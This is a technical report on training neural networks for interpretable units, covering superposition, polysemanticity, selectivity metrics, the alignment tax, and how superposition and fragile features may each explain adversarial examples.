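# Training neural networks for interpretable units: effects on accuracy, robustness and capability

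## Interpretable units, robustness and how each is measured

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually replacing negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what each unit will respond to. After training, researchers can describe some units in a few words, such as "responds to curved edges", but no short description fits others.

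Some training methods aim to produce more describable elements. Others, such as dropout, change what the elements respond to as a side effect. The practical question is how these methods affect a network's accuracy, its robustness to noise and attack, and its capability for a given amount of computing. Researchers disagree on whether training should encourage or inhibit describable elements, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, calls the matter unsettled.

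### Units, features and superposition

A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional network, one channel. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, slide each small filter over every position of an image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the filter matches the image.

An interpretable unit is one whose activity a person can describe by a single concept and then predict on new inputs. The definition requires prediction because finding a word that predicts a unit's response to a new image is much harder than finding one that covers the ten images that activate it most. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that one can recognise across different contexts. They add that a network may use concepts for which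 people have no name.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, are a good example of interpretable units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a family of units that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. If one slowly rotates a picture that excites one unit, that unit's activation falls and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rises. Artificial drawings of curves also excite the units, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly. Olah and colleagues concede that some rare other stimulus might also excite the units, but the description predicts nearly all of their behavior. A unit like this, which responds to one feature, is called monosemantic.

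The same network contains a unit labelled 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting some subtle feature that cats and cars share by generating images that activate the unit as much as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared feature. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is polysemantic. Polysemantic units make it harder to trace a network's reasoning through its connections. If a unit that responds to five features feeds another unit that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 relations at once.

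The number of meanings a unit has depends partly on how broadly one defines concepts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, describe monosemantic neurons as responding selectively to coherent concepts, but deciding which concepts are coherent takes some judgement. For example, a unit that fires for cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a single concept, but two if each species is a separate concept.

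A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered limiting the word to properties that people understand, and decided against it, since a protein-folding program might well rely on some chemical structure that nobody has recognised yet. They treat a feature as a direction. Take a layer with n units and read their n outputs as coordinates, so that the layer's state on one input is a vector h in a space of n dimensions. Each feature i has its own direction f_i in that space, here a vector of length one, and a strength a_i that is zero when the feature is absent. The state of the layer is then the sum

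h = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m = Σ a_i f_i

If each direction f_i runs along the axis of one unit, and no two features share an axis, every unit is monosemantic. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions (m greater than n), so some directions must overlap. This causes interference, in which one feature falsely activates another whose direction overlaps with its own. For example, if the directions for "dog snout" and "car wheel" have an overlap (a dot product) of 0.2, a picture with a wheel at strength 1 and no dog will still give a snout reading of 0.2, which later layers must either filter out or tolerate.

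Superposition always produces polysemantic units, but units can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer might have two units and two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the units' axes. Each unit then responds to both features, even though the layer has no more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists this as one of three ways to get polysemantic units without superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

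Asking about single units makes sense only in some parts of a network. In most layers, a nonlinear step, such as cutting off negative values, acts on each unit separately, which gives the units' axes a special role. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also has a shared channel called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. No operation there singles out the axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match and get a model that behaves identically. An axis there would therefore be interpretable only by chance.

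### Two ways to score a unit

The class selectivity index measures how much more a unit responds to its preferred class than to the rest. It came into the field through *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by Ari Morcos and colleagues, who modelled it on indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, compute it for image classifiers as follows. For each picture, they average a unit's feature map into one number. They then average those numbers over all pictures of each class, take the highest class average, μ_max, and the mean over the remaining classes, μ_rest, and form

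SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit with a mean response of 0.9 to its best class and 0.3 to the others scores (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. To score a whole network, Leavitt and Morcos average within each layer and then across layers, so that the deeper layers, which have more units, do not dominate. The formula is differentiable, so one can add it to the training loss as a selectivity regularizer, a term that raises or lowers mean class selectivity during training.

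Units with very different response patterns can get the same index. Suppose there are ten classes and a unit scores 0.5 with the averages above. It might respond at 0.3 to every class other than its preferred one, which makes it selective for a single class. Or it might respond at just under 0.9 to three of the other nine classes and not at all to the remaining six, which makes it a detector for a group of four classes. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge the related limitation that a unit carrying some information about many classes gets a low score, however useful it is.

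Network Dissection starts from concepts instead of classes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of pictures with 1,197 labelled concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Scoring a unit takes four steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
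2. Enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the labelled picture and keep the regions above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the unit's regions and the labelled regions coincide by the total area that either of them covers, summed over the whole collection. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, keep only the best.

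The score of a layer is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions each cover 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels are enough. Bau and colleagues chose it for comparing networks, and they report that other cut-offs change the counts but leave the order of the networks stable. A unit that detects something outside the 1,197 concepts scores badly even if it is interpretable. Because only the top label is kept, a polysemantic unit can also be mistaken for a detector of a single concept. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) points out this last limitation too.

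The two scores are not interchangeable, although people sometimes treat them that way. Bau and colleagues show a unit that detects table lamps in a network trained to classify places. The unit is easy to understand, but lamps appear in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so it responds to several classes, which lowers its class selectivity. Conversely, a classifier with the class "apiary" might have a unit that fires at white mesh, hexagonal comb and stacked wooden boxes. If those things appear almost only in pictures of beekeeping, the unit's selectivity is close to 1 even though it is polysemantic. A study that raises or lowers class selectivity therefore provides only indirect evidence about interpretable units.

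Neither score tests whether the network uses the unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the journal paper on the method, defines interpretability as "the degree of alignment with human-interpretable concepts", which requires only correlation. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activity by hand changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

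### Three meanings of "sparse"

Much of the work on interpretable units is described as work on sparsity, a term with several meanings. Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input, though each unit may still be polysemantic and have thousands of connections. Weight sparsity means that most connections in the network are exactly zero, so a unit takes input from only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train weight-sparse language models, in the sparsest of which about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also add mild activation sparsity, allowing one activation in four to be nonzero. They distinguish these models from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their blocks for each input but whose weights are almost all nonzero.

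A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations of a finished model, that rewrites each activation vector as a sparse list of features from a much larger dictionary. Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding the original vector and the total strength of the features in the list. The original model's weights do not change, so an SAE cannot lower that model's accuracy unless someone replaces the real activations with the rebuilt ones. However, it can miss part of what the model computes. This report uses SAEs mostly as a point of comparison because they interpret a finished model, whereas the methods studied here train for interpretable units from the start.

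Dropout slightly resembles activation sparsity, but it switches off randomly chosen units at each training step and leaves them all on after training. Its usual purpose is to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely.

### What "robustness" covers

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network gets right. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the loss on unseen text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment. Capability at a given amount of compute is how well a network does on these measures when trained with that much compute.

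Corruption robustness is a network's accuracy on inputs damaged in ways that do not target the model. It is measured as the average accuracy on c(x), where x is an input and c is a corruption drawn according to its real-world frequency. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, which applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

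Robustness to damaged pictures can be reported as accuracy on those pictures or as the drop in accuracy from clean ones, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose network A scores 90% on clean pictures and 60% on damaged ones, while network B scores 70% and 58%. A is more accurate on damaged pictures, but it loses 30 points to the damage and B loses only 12. Hendrycks and Dietterich compute both the error on damaged pictures and the rise in error from clean ones, since a network can look robust just because it was more accurate to begin with.

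Adversarial robustness measures a network's worst-case rather than average performance when an attacker can make small changes to each input, within a fixed limit, to make the network fail. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses two common attacks. The fast gradient sign method calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent repeats that step many times. The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the network on inputs altered by such attacks. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) gives the standard formula, in which an inner step looks for the alteration with the highest loss and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

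*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) points out that measuring worst-case accuracy exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem, one with no known fast general method, for every test input. Researchers instead report accuracy against the attacks they tried, which is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Gradient masking can make this overestimate larger. If the loss hardly changes around an input, or changes erratically, a gradient-based attack gets no useful direction and fails, even though another kind of search would find harmful alterations. The network then looks robust when it isn't, so researchers have to rule out gradient masking before claiming that a training method brings adversarial robustness.

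Papers on interpretable units also use "robustness" to mean tolerance of bad or scarce training data. The test inputs are clean, but some training labels are wrong or each class has only a few training examples. A network can tolerate such training data well and do badly under attack, or the other way round.

### The alignment tax

People who work on AI safety care about this because they want to check models from the inside. Testing a model's behaviour can show that it has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, since testers may not have tried the right prompt. Barez and colleagues list this among the cases that require examining a model's mechanism, along with hidden intentions and guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs tested. Interpretable units would make the mechanism easier to examine, provided developers are willing to train models that have them.

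Whether they are willing depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the capability, compute or accuracy that a developer gives up to make a model safer or easier to check. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry describes a range from "no tax", where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to "max tax", where the aligned model loses all its performance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the tax as the capability lost on a fixed set of tests, or as the training compute equivalent to that loss, with the level of safety held constant. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, instead counts compute at the time of use. For example, the tax is 100% if the safer model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one to match the less safe model. Leike also counts development effort and delay, and notes that the performance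 tax can be negative. Interpretable units would have a negative tax if they made models more robust with no other drawbacks.

The acceptable tax depends on what the model is for. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that safety methods with a low tax are more likely to be adopted. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be too high for a product whose customers can easily switch to a competitor, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory.

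## The case that interpretable units cost capability

Supporters of this position argue that a network can do more with the same number of units when features share them. Elhage and colleagues give the example of language models, which store information about people with only a modest public presence. The names of such people presumably make up less than one in a million of the words in the training data, so a unit reserved for one of them would be inactive almost all the time. If many rare features share a unit instead, they seldom interfere with each other, and the network can do the work of a much larger one. Elhage and colleagues think networks could probably be trained without superposition, but at a "large performance cost" for a fixed number of units.

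### Two features on one unit

The smallest example has two features and one unit. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and when active has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has to pass both strengths, x_1 and x_2, through the unit and reconstruct them from its output.

To share the unit, the network gives the first feature a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, so the unit's value, which can be negative in this example, is h = x_1 − x_2. The readout estimates x_1 as ReLU(h) and x_2 as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the estimates are 0.8 and 0, both correct. Errors arise only when both features are active. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.5 and 0, each 0.3 too low.

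Both readings always fall short by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, so the two squared errors together average 1/3 when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The expected error is therefore

E_shared = p²/3

The alternative is to give the unit to the first feature and always guess the mean, p/2, for the second. The error is then the variance of the second feature:

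E_dedicated = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing gives a lower error than dedicating the unit to one feature when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the shared unit has an error of about 0.0008, roughly a twentieth of the dedicated unit's 0.016. A second unit would remove the error entirely, since each feature could then have its own. In this example, making the units monosemantic therefore doubles the network's width to avoid an error that was already small.

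Sharing works only because the readout is nonlinear. Without the ReLU, a feature active alone at strength x would produce a false reading of −x for the other feature, and the expected error would rise to 2p/3, which is worse than dropping a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when features are either on or off, even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

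Networks learn these solutions through training alone. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this task, varying how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered. Depending on these two settings, the networks left the second feature out, stored it in superposition with the first, or gave it the only dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. With five features and two dimensions, networks trained on dense features represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

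Those experiments concern directions rather than units, because the hidden layer's axes are no different from any other directions in it. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 ReLU units to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 units can handle only 20 features. Every unit was monosemantic when features were active 30% of the time, and highly polysemantic when they were active 0.1% of the time.

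### Which features get a dimension of their own

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat superposition as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that the layer spends on it. If w_i is the vector of weights that carries feature i into the layer, its capacity is

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

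where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each of the two features on the shared unit above has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once the layer is full, giving one feature more means giving others less.

At the lowest loss, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and a little more capacity for any of them would reduce the loss equally. A more important feature can still benefit more than these from extra capacity when it already has a full dimension, so it keeps the whole dimension. A minor feature can benefit less than these even from its first small amount of capacity, so it gets none.

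The size of that middle group depends on sparsity. Scherlis and colleagues solve the case of a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer units than features. Its loss has one term for errors in the features' weights and another for interference between pairs of features. Two rare features seldom occur together, so the rarer the features, the less interference matters relative to the other term. They measure sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. When kurtosis is above 3, capacity has diminishing returns, so the network does better by spreading it over several features. At 3 or below, returns don't diminish, and each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

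For a network with six features and three units, their formulas give the importance at which a feature gets its own dimension. Suppose each feature is active 5% of the time and, when active, is equally likely to take any value in a range around zero, which makes the kurtosis 36. If five features are equally important, the sixth gets its own dimension once it is about 2.3 times as important as each of the others, and the network drops it if it is less than about 0.09 times as important. Between those thresholds, it shares dimensions with other features. If the features are active 60% of the time, the kurtosis is 3 and no level of importance leads to sharing.

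On this account, banning features from sharing dimensions would harm rare and minor features but have little effect on the most important ones, which mostly have their own dimensions already. Elhage and colleagues found that the simplest remedy, a training penalty on total activation, removes superposition from their toy networks, and they likewise interpret it as, in effect, deleting features below a certain importance. However, a feature with its own dimension may still not have its own unit, and Scherlis and colleagues leave aside polysemantic units that arise without superposition.

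### Computing with shared units

Networks also have to compute new features, such as "golden fur and floppy ears", from the ones they store. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that receives m on/off features, only a few of them on at once, and must compute, for every pair, whether both are on. The direct method uses one monosemantic unit per pair to compute ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which is 1 only if both features are on. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 units.

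Their alternative connects each unit to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that the unit responds whenever at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the units connected to both feature 3 and feature 17 shows whether both features are on. If they are, all of these units respond. If only feature 3 is on, a unit responds only if its subset contains another active feature, which is rare enough when few features are active that it has little effect on the average. The number of units then grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, or roughly as the square root of m if the input features are themselves in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a different circuit for the same task, with dense rather than sparse connections.

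Computing results still takes many more units than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider networks that can be set to compute any chosen list of ANDs, with at most two inputs on at a time. The following estimates are for a list of a million ANDs and ignore constant factors. Storing which results are true takes about 20 dimensions. Their construction computes the results with about 20,000 units per layer, and they prove that no network of fixed depth and precision could handle all such lists with fewer than about 4,500. Using a separate unit for each result would take a million, so sharing units still saves a great deal.

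These results hold for large enough networks, which may have to be very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the logarithmic term in the bound of Hänni and colleagues is about 25 billion, which must then be divided by the square of the tolerated error. Using one unit per pair of features would take about 500 billion units. Taken at face value, the bound therefore gives no saving once the tolerated error is below about 0.22.

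It is also uncertain whether training finds such circuits. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 units that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the training target mixed the features together, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the task without mixing. With the usual squared error, it computed only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, it learned a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 units. Elhage and colleagues did get sharing with squared error when the task was to compute absolute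 values, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the loss. If a network wouldn't have shared its units anyway, a ban on sharing doesn't reduce its capability.

### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have a version of the argument that does not assume a shortage of units. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in flexible behaviour, have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of things, such as a certain picture under a certain rule. In *Why neurons mix* (2016), Fusi, Miller and Rigotti argue that this gives the brain a high-dimensional code, from which simple readouts can extract many different answers.

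Suppose a = 1 when an animal sees a face, b = 1 when a rule is in force, and the animal should press a lever when exactly one of these is true. One unit responds to a and another to b. A simple readout adds up the units' weighted responses and compares the total with a threshold. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, but their sum would have to stay below it. The threshold also can't be negative, since the animal should do nothing when a and b are both 0. No weights meet all these conditions. But if a third unit responds only when a and b are both 1, the readout a + b − 2ab gives the right answer. The third unit adds a dimension to the code, so a simple readout can now learn any rule that sorts the four situations into "press" and "don't press".

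The mixing has to be nonlinear, since a unit that computed a + b would add nothing new. A nonlinear unit can still be interpretable. For example, a unit for "face while the rule is in force" has a single meaning that a person could name and test. But 20 yes/no variables have over a million combinations, too many to give each its own unit. Units that mix the variables at random can cover many combinations at once, but they have no short description. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND available to a linear readout, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of units. An AND can therefore be readable from a layer without the network ever using it, so high dimensionality alone is weak evidence of how much capability a network gets from mixing.

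### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their prediction error, or loss, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that superposition helps explain this curve. They use a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network in which some features are much more common than others. They control superposition through weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights during training. Strong decay leaves only the common features in the network, while reversing the rule makes the network store nearly all the features.

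With little superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. If the frequency of a feature is proportional to 1/rank^1.2, for example, the loss falls with width only as 1/width^0.2, so halving it requires a network 32 times as wide. With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference between features. When many directions are spread evenly in m dimensions, where m is the network's width, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This relationship between width and loss holds for a wide range of feature frequencies. At equal width, the toy networks with more superposition also had lower loss.

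Liu and colleagues then examined four families of older open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a feature. Excluding the part of the loss that does not depend on size, they found that loss fell as 1/width^(0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted exponent of 1. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They suggest encouraging superposition, the opposite of training for monosemantic units, so that smaller models can match larger ones.

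The match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues point out that it does not identify the mechanism. Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that process the features must contribute to the loss too. The overlaps they measured are also in the final step, which turns the residual stream into predictions. Since the residual stream has no privileged axes, superposition there doesn't determine whether the units inside the layers are interpretable. A model might have superposition in its residual stream and still have monosemantic units elsewhere, though it would need enough of those units.

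### Are features sparse?

The case depends on features being sparse. Elhage and colleagues assume that they are, because most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words have nothing to do with any given person. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. When features are dense, the toy networks give them separate dimensions anyway.

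How well features can share a unit depends on how often they coincide, so rarity isn't enough either. In the two-feature example, if the features are always active together, with independent strengths, the shared unit has an error of p/3, which is worse than the dedicated unit's at every value of p. If they never coincide, the shared unit makes no errors. Shi and colleagues report that, in larger layers, the width must grow almost as k² if a single linear readout has to recover every possible combination of k active features. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore takes nearly four times the width, whereas adding more features to the dictionary takes very little extra width. Sharing helps most with large collections of features that rarely coincide, such as facts about obscure people, and much less with features that a model needs on almost every input.

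### Is width fixed?

The case also assumes that the number of units is the limiting resource. Elhage and colleagues themselves object that the real limit is computation. In a standard network every unit uses computation on every input, so the two limits are equivalent, but in mixture-of-experts models they differ. In the ideal version, inactive units would use no computation. Developers could then split a polysemantic unit into one unit per feature without adding computation, except on inputs where several of the features are active, and on those inputs interference would have impaired the shared unit anyway. Real mixture-of-experts models fall short of this ideal because they switch whole blocks of units on and off, and Elhage and colleagues leave open how far engineers could take the idea.

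In an ordinary transformer, the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so doubling the width without adding parameters means cutting the depth to a quarter. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, with up to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. By that rule, a model with ten times the parameters should be nearly three times as deep but less than twice as wide. A developer who used all the extra parameters to widen the model, to give more features their own units, would get a worse model.

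However, some networks have polysemantic units even though they could separate their features without losing any. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with enough units for every feature to have its own. Some units still represented several features, because the random starting weights happened to favour the same unit for each of them and training kept that arrangement.

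## The case that interpretable units make models more robust

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that superposition makes networks easier to attack. The interference it causes does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that make the interference large. If they are right, giving each feature its own direction, and ideally its own unit, would make a network harder to fool as well as easier to interpret. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network fail. They accept that superposition adds capability, and expect that a robust network would lose some of that capability.

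### Triggering a feature through its neighbours

Suppose a layer reads a target feature by taking the dot product of its state with the feature's direction, f_t. The target overlaps with m other features, and e_i = f_t · f_i is its overlap with feature i. If an attacker changes the strength of feature i by d_i, the target's reading shifts by d_i e_i. The shifts add up:

shift = d_1 e_1 + d_2 e_2 + … + d_m e_m = Σ d_i e_i

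The attacker has to keep the whole perturbation small, so let its length, √(Σ d_i²), be 1. The largest shift is then √(Σ e_i²), which occurs when each d_i is proportional to e_i.

If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, the best attack of length 1 changes each of them by 0.1, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. This shifts the target's measured value by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. The target then appears fully present, even though the attacker made only small changes to other features.

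In a random perturbation of the same length, about half the changes raise the reading and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is √(Σ e_i² / m), which here is 0.1. When the overlaps are equal, a chosen perturbation shifts the reading √m times as far as a typical random one. A network can therefore do well in tests with random noise and still fail on a chosen perturbation of the same size.

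Networks partly compensate for interference by learning negative biases, constants that lower each reading so that the ReLU cuts off weak ones. Suppose the target's bias is −0.3. On an ordinary input, perhaps four of the 100 other features are active at strength 0.5. The bias removes the resulting interference of 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. A random perturbation of length 1 gets past the bias only about once in a thousand tries, but the adversarially chosen one produces a reading of 1.0, of which 0.7 gets through. A bias of −1 would stop it, but would also cut off the target at any strength up to 1. Elhage and colleagues point out that more training data wouldn't help either, because superposition gives the lowest loss on sparse features even with unlimited data.

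This argument is about overlapping directions, which are not quite the same as uninterpretable units. Suppose a single unit reads the target in the example and each feature corresponds to one class. Without the bias, the unit responds at 1 to its own class and at 0.1 to the others, so its class selectivity is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. With the bias, it doesn't respond to the other classes, so its selectivity is 1. A person could describe the unit by one concept and predict its response to nearly every ordinary picture, yet the attack would still work. Conversely, polysemantic units don't allow this attack if the features' own directions are at right angles. Training for interpretable units therefore prevents this attack only if it also removes the weak overlaps.

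### From features to pixels

The derivation lets the attacker adjust each feature directly. That is realistic in the toy networks, whose inputs are the features themselves, but someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, prove a result about input changes for networks that compress their input linearly and then read off a score for each class. Let E be the matrix that carries the input into the compressed layer, and w_c the direction in that layer from which the network reads class c. For a given length, the perturbation that most raises the score of a wrong class b relative to the true class a is proportional to

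Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

It changes each part of the input according to how closely that part's direction lines up with the difference between the two classes. When the class directions overlap, it also changes parts that are evidence for quite different classes.

The evidence for real image classifiers, which have many nonlinear layers, is correlational. In one network with an artificially narrow final layer, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", consistent with the overlaps between the class directions. Some overlap is unavoidable in many ordinary classifiers, such as ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions.

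Gorton and Lewis also suggest that attacks compound across layers, because an attacker can exploit the overlaps in one layer and pass the false activations on to the next. This is conjecture, since their toy networks have a single hidden layer. How much superposition matters in practice is also unknown. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack when superposition formed, but they were hesitant to say how far this explains attacks on real models. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

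### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had already given a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that training data contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it.

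Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f(x) of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and non-robust otherwise. For example, a faint texture might have an average of 0.5. If the attacker can lower y·f(x) by 1 on every input, the average falls to −0.5, and the texture now points to the wrong class on average.

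Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They slightly altered a picture of a dog, for example, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the wrong classes at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they used the same wrong class for every picture from a given class, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently give wrong answers. The network still got 43.7% right. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real pictures.

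They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network, so at least part of the vulnerability to adversarial examples comes from the data.

This account gives a second reason to expect interpretable units to make a network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on fragile patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. A network made up entirely of interpretable units would therefore have to do without those patterns, which would remove a source of weakness but also whatever accuracy the patterns provide.

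### Comparing the two accounts

Gorton and Lewis list six facts about adversarial examples that they think superposition can explain. Fragile features could also explain each of them.

| Observation | Explanation from superposition | Explanation from fragile features |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | Attackers can move a feature through the features that overlap with it | Networks use predictive patterns that a tiny change can reverse |
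| The perturbations look like noise | They change many features that have nothing in common with the target except overlap | The patterns are predictive but mean nothing to people |
| Attacks on one network often fool another | Similar data lead networks to arrange their features similarly | Similar data contain the same fragile patterns |
| Adversarial training is difficult and lowers clean accuracy | The network gives up superposition, and capacity with it | The network gives up useful patterns |
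| Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret | With less superposition, units can be monosemantic | The remaining features are closer to those that people use |
| Networks can learn real classes from mislabelled, attacked pictures | The attacks contain combinations of useful features | The attacks contain patterns that predict the label |

Most of the explanations from superposition are one-sentence sketches of why already known facts hold. The explanation for why attacks transfer between networks has more support. Elhage and colleagues suggested that correlations in the data might determine how features are arranged, and Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of their linear networks have the same best attacks if the networks' directions differ only by a rotation. The experiment with mislabelled pictures supports the fragile-features account somewhat more than it supports superposition,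 because Ilyas and colleagues designed it to test their account, and the explanation from superposition came six years later.

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a network wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Such a network should be much harder to attack if the problem is interference, while fragile features would be just as easy to reverse, even if each had its own unit. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks on their synthetic networks once each class had its own dimension. But every input in that task is genuine evidence for its class, so there were no fragile patterns to exploit, and the result can't rule them out in photographs.

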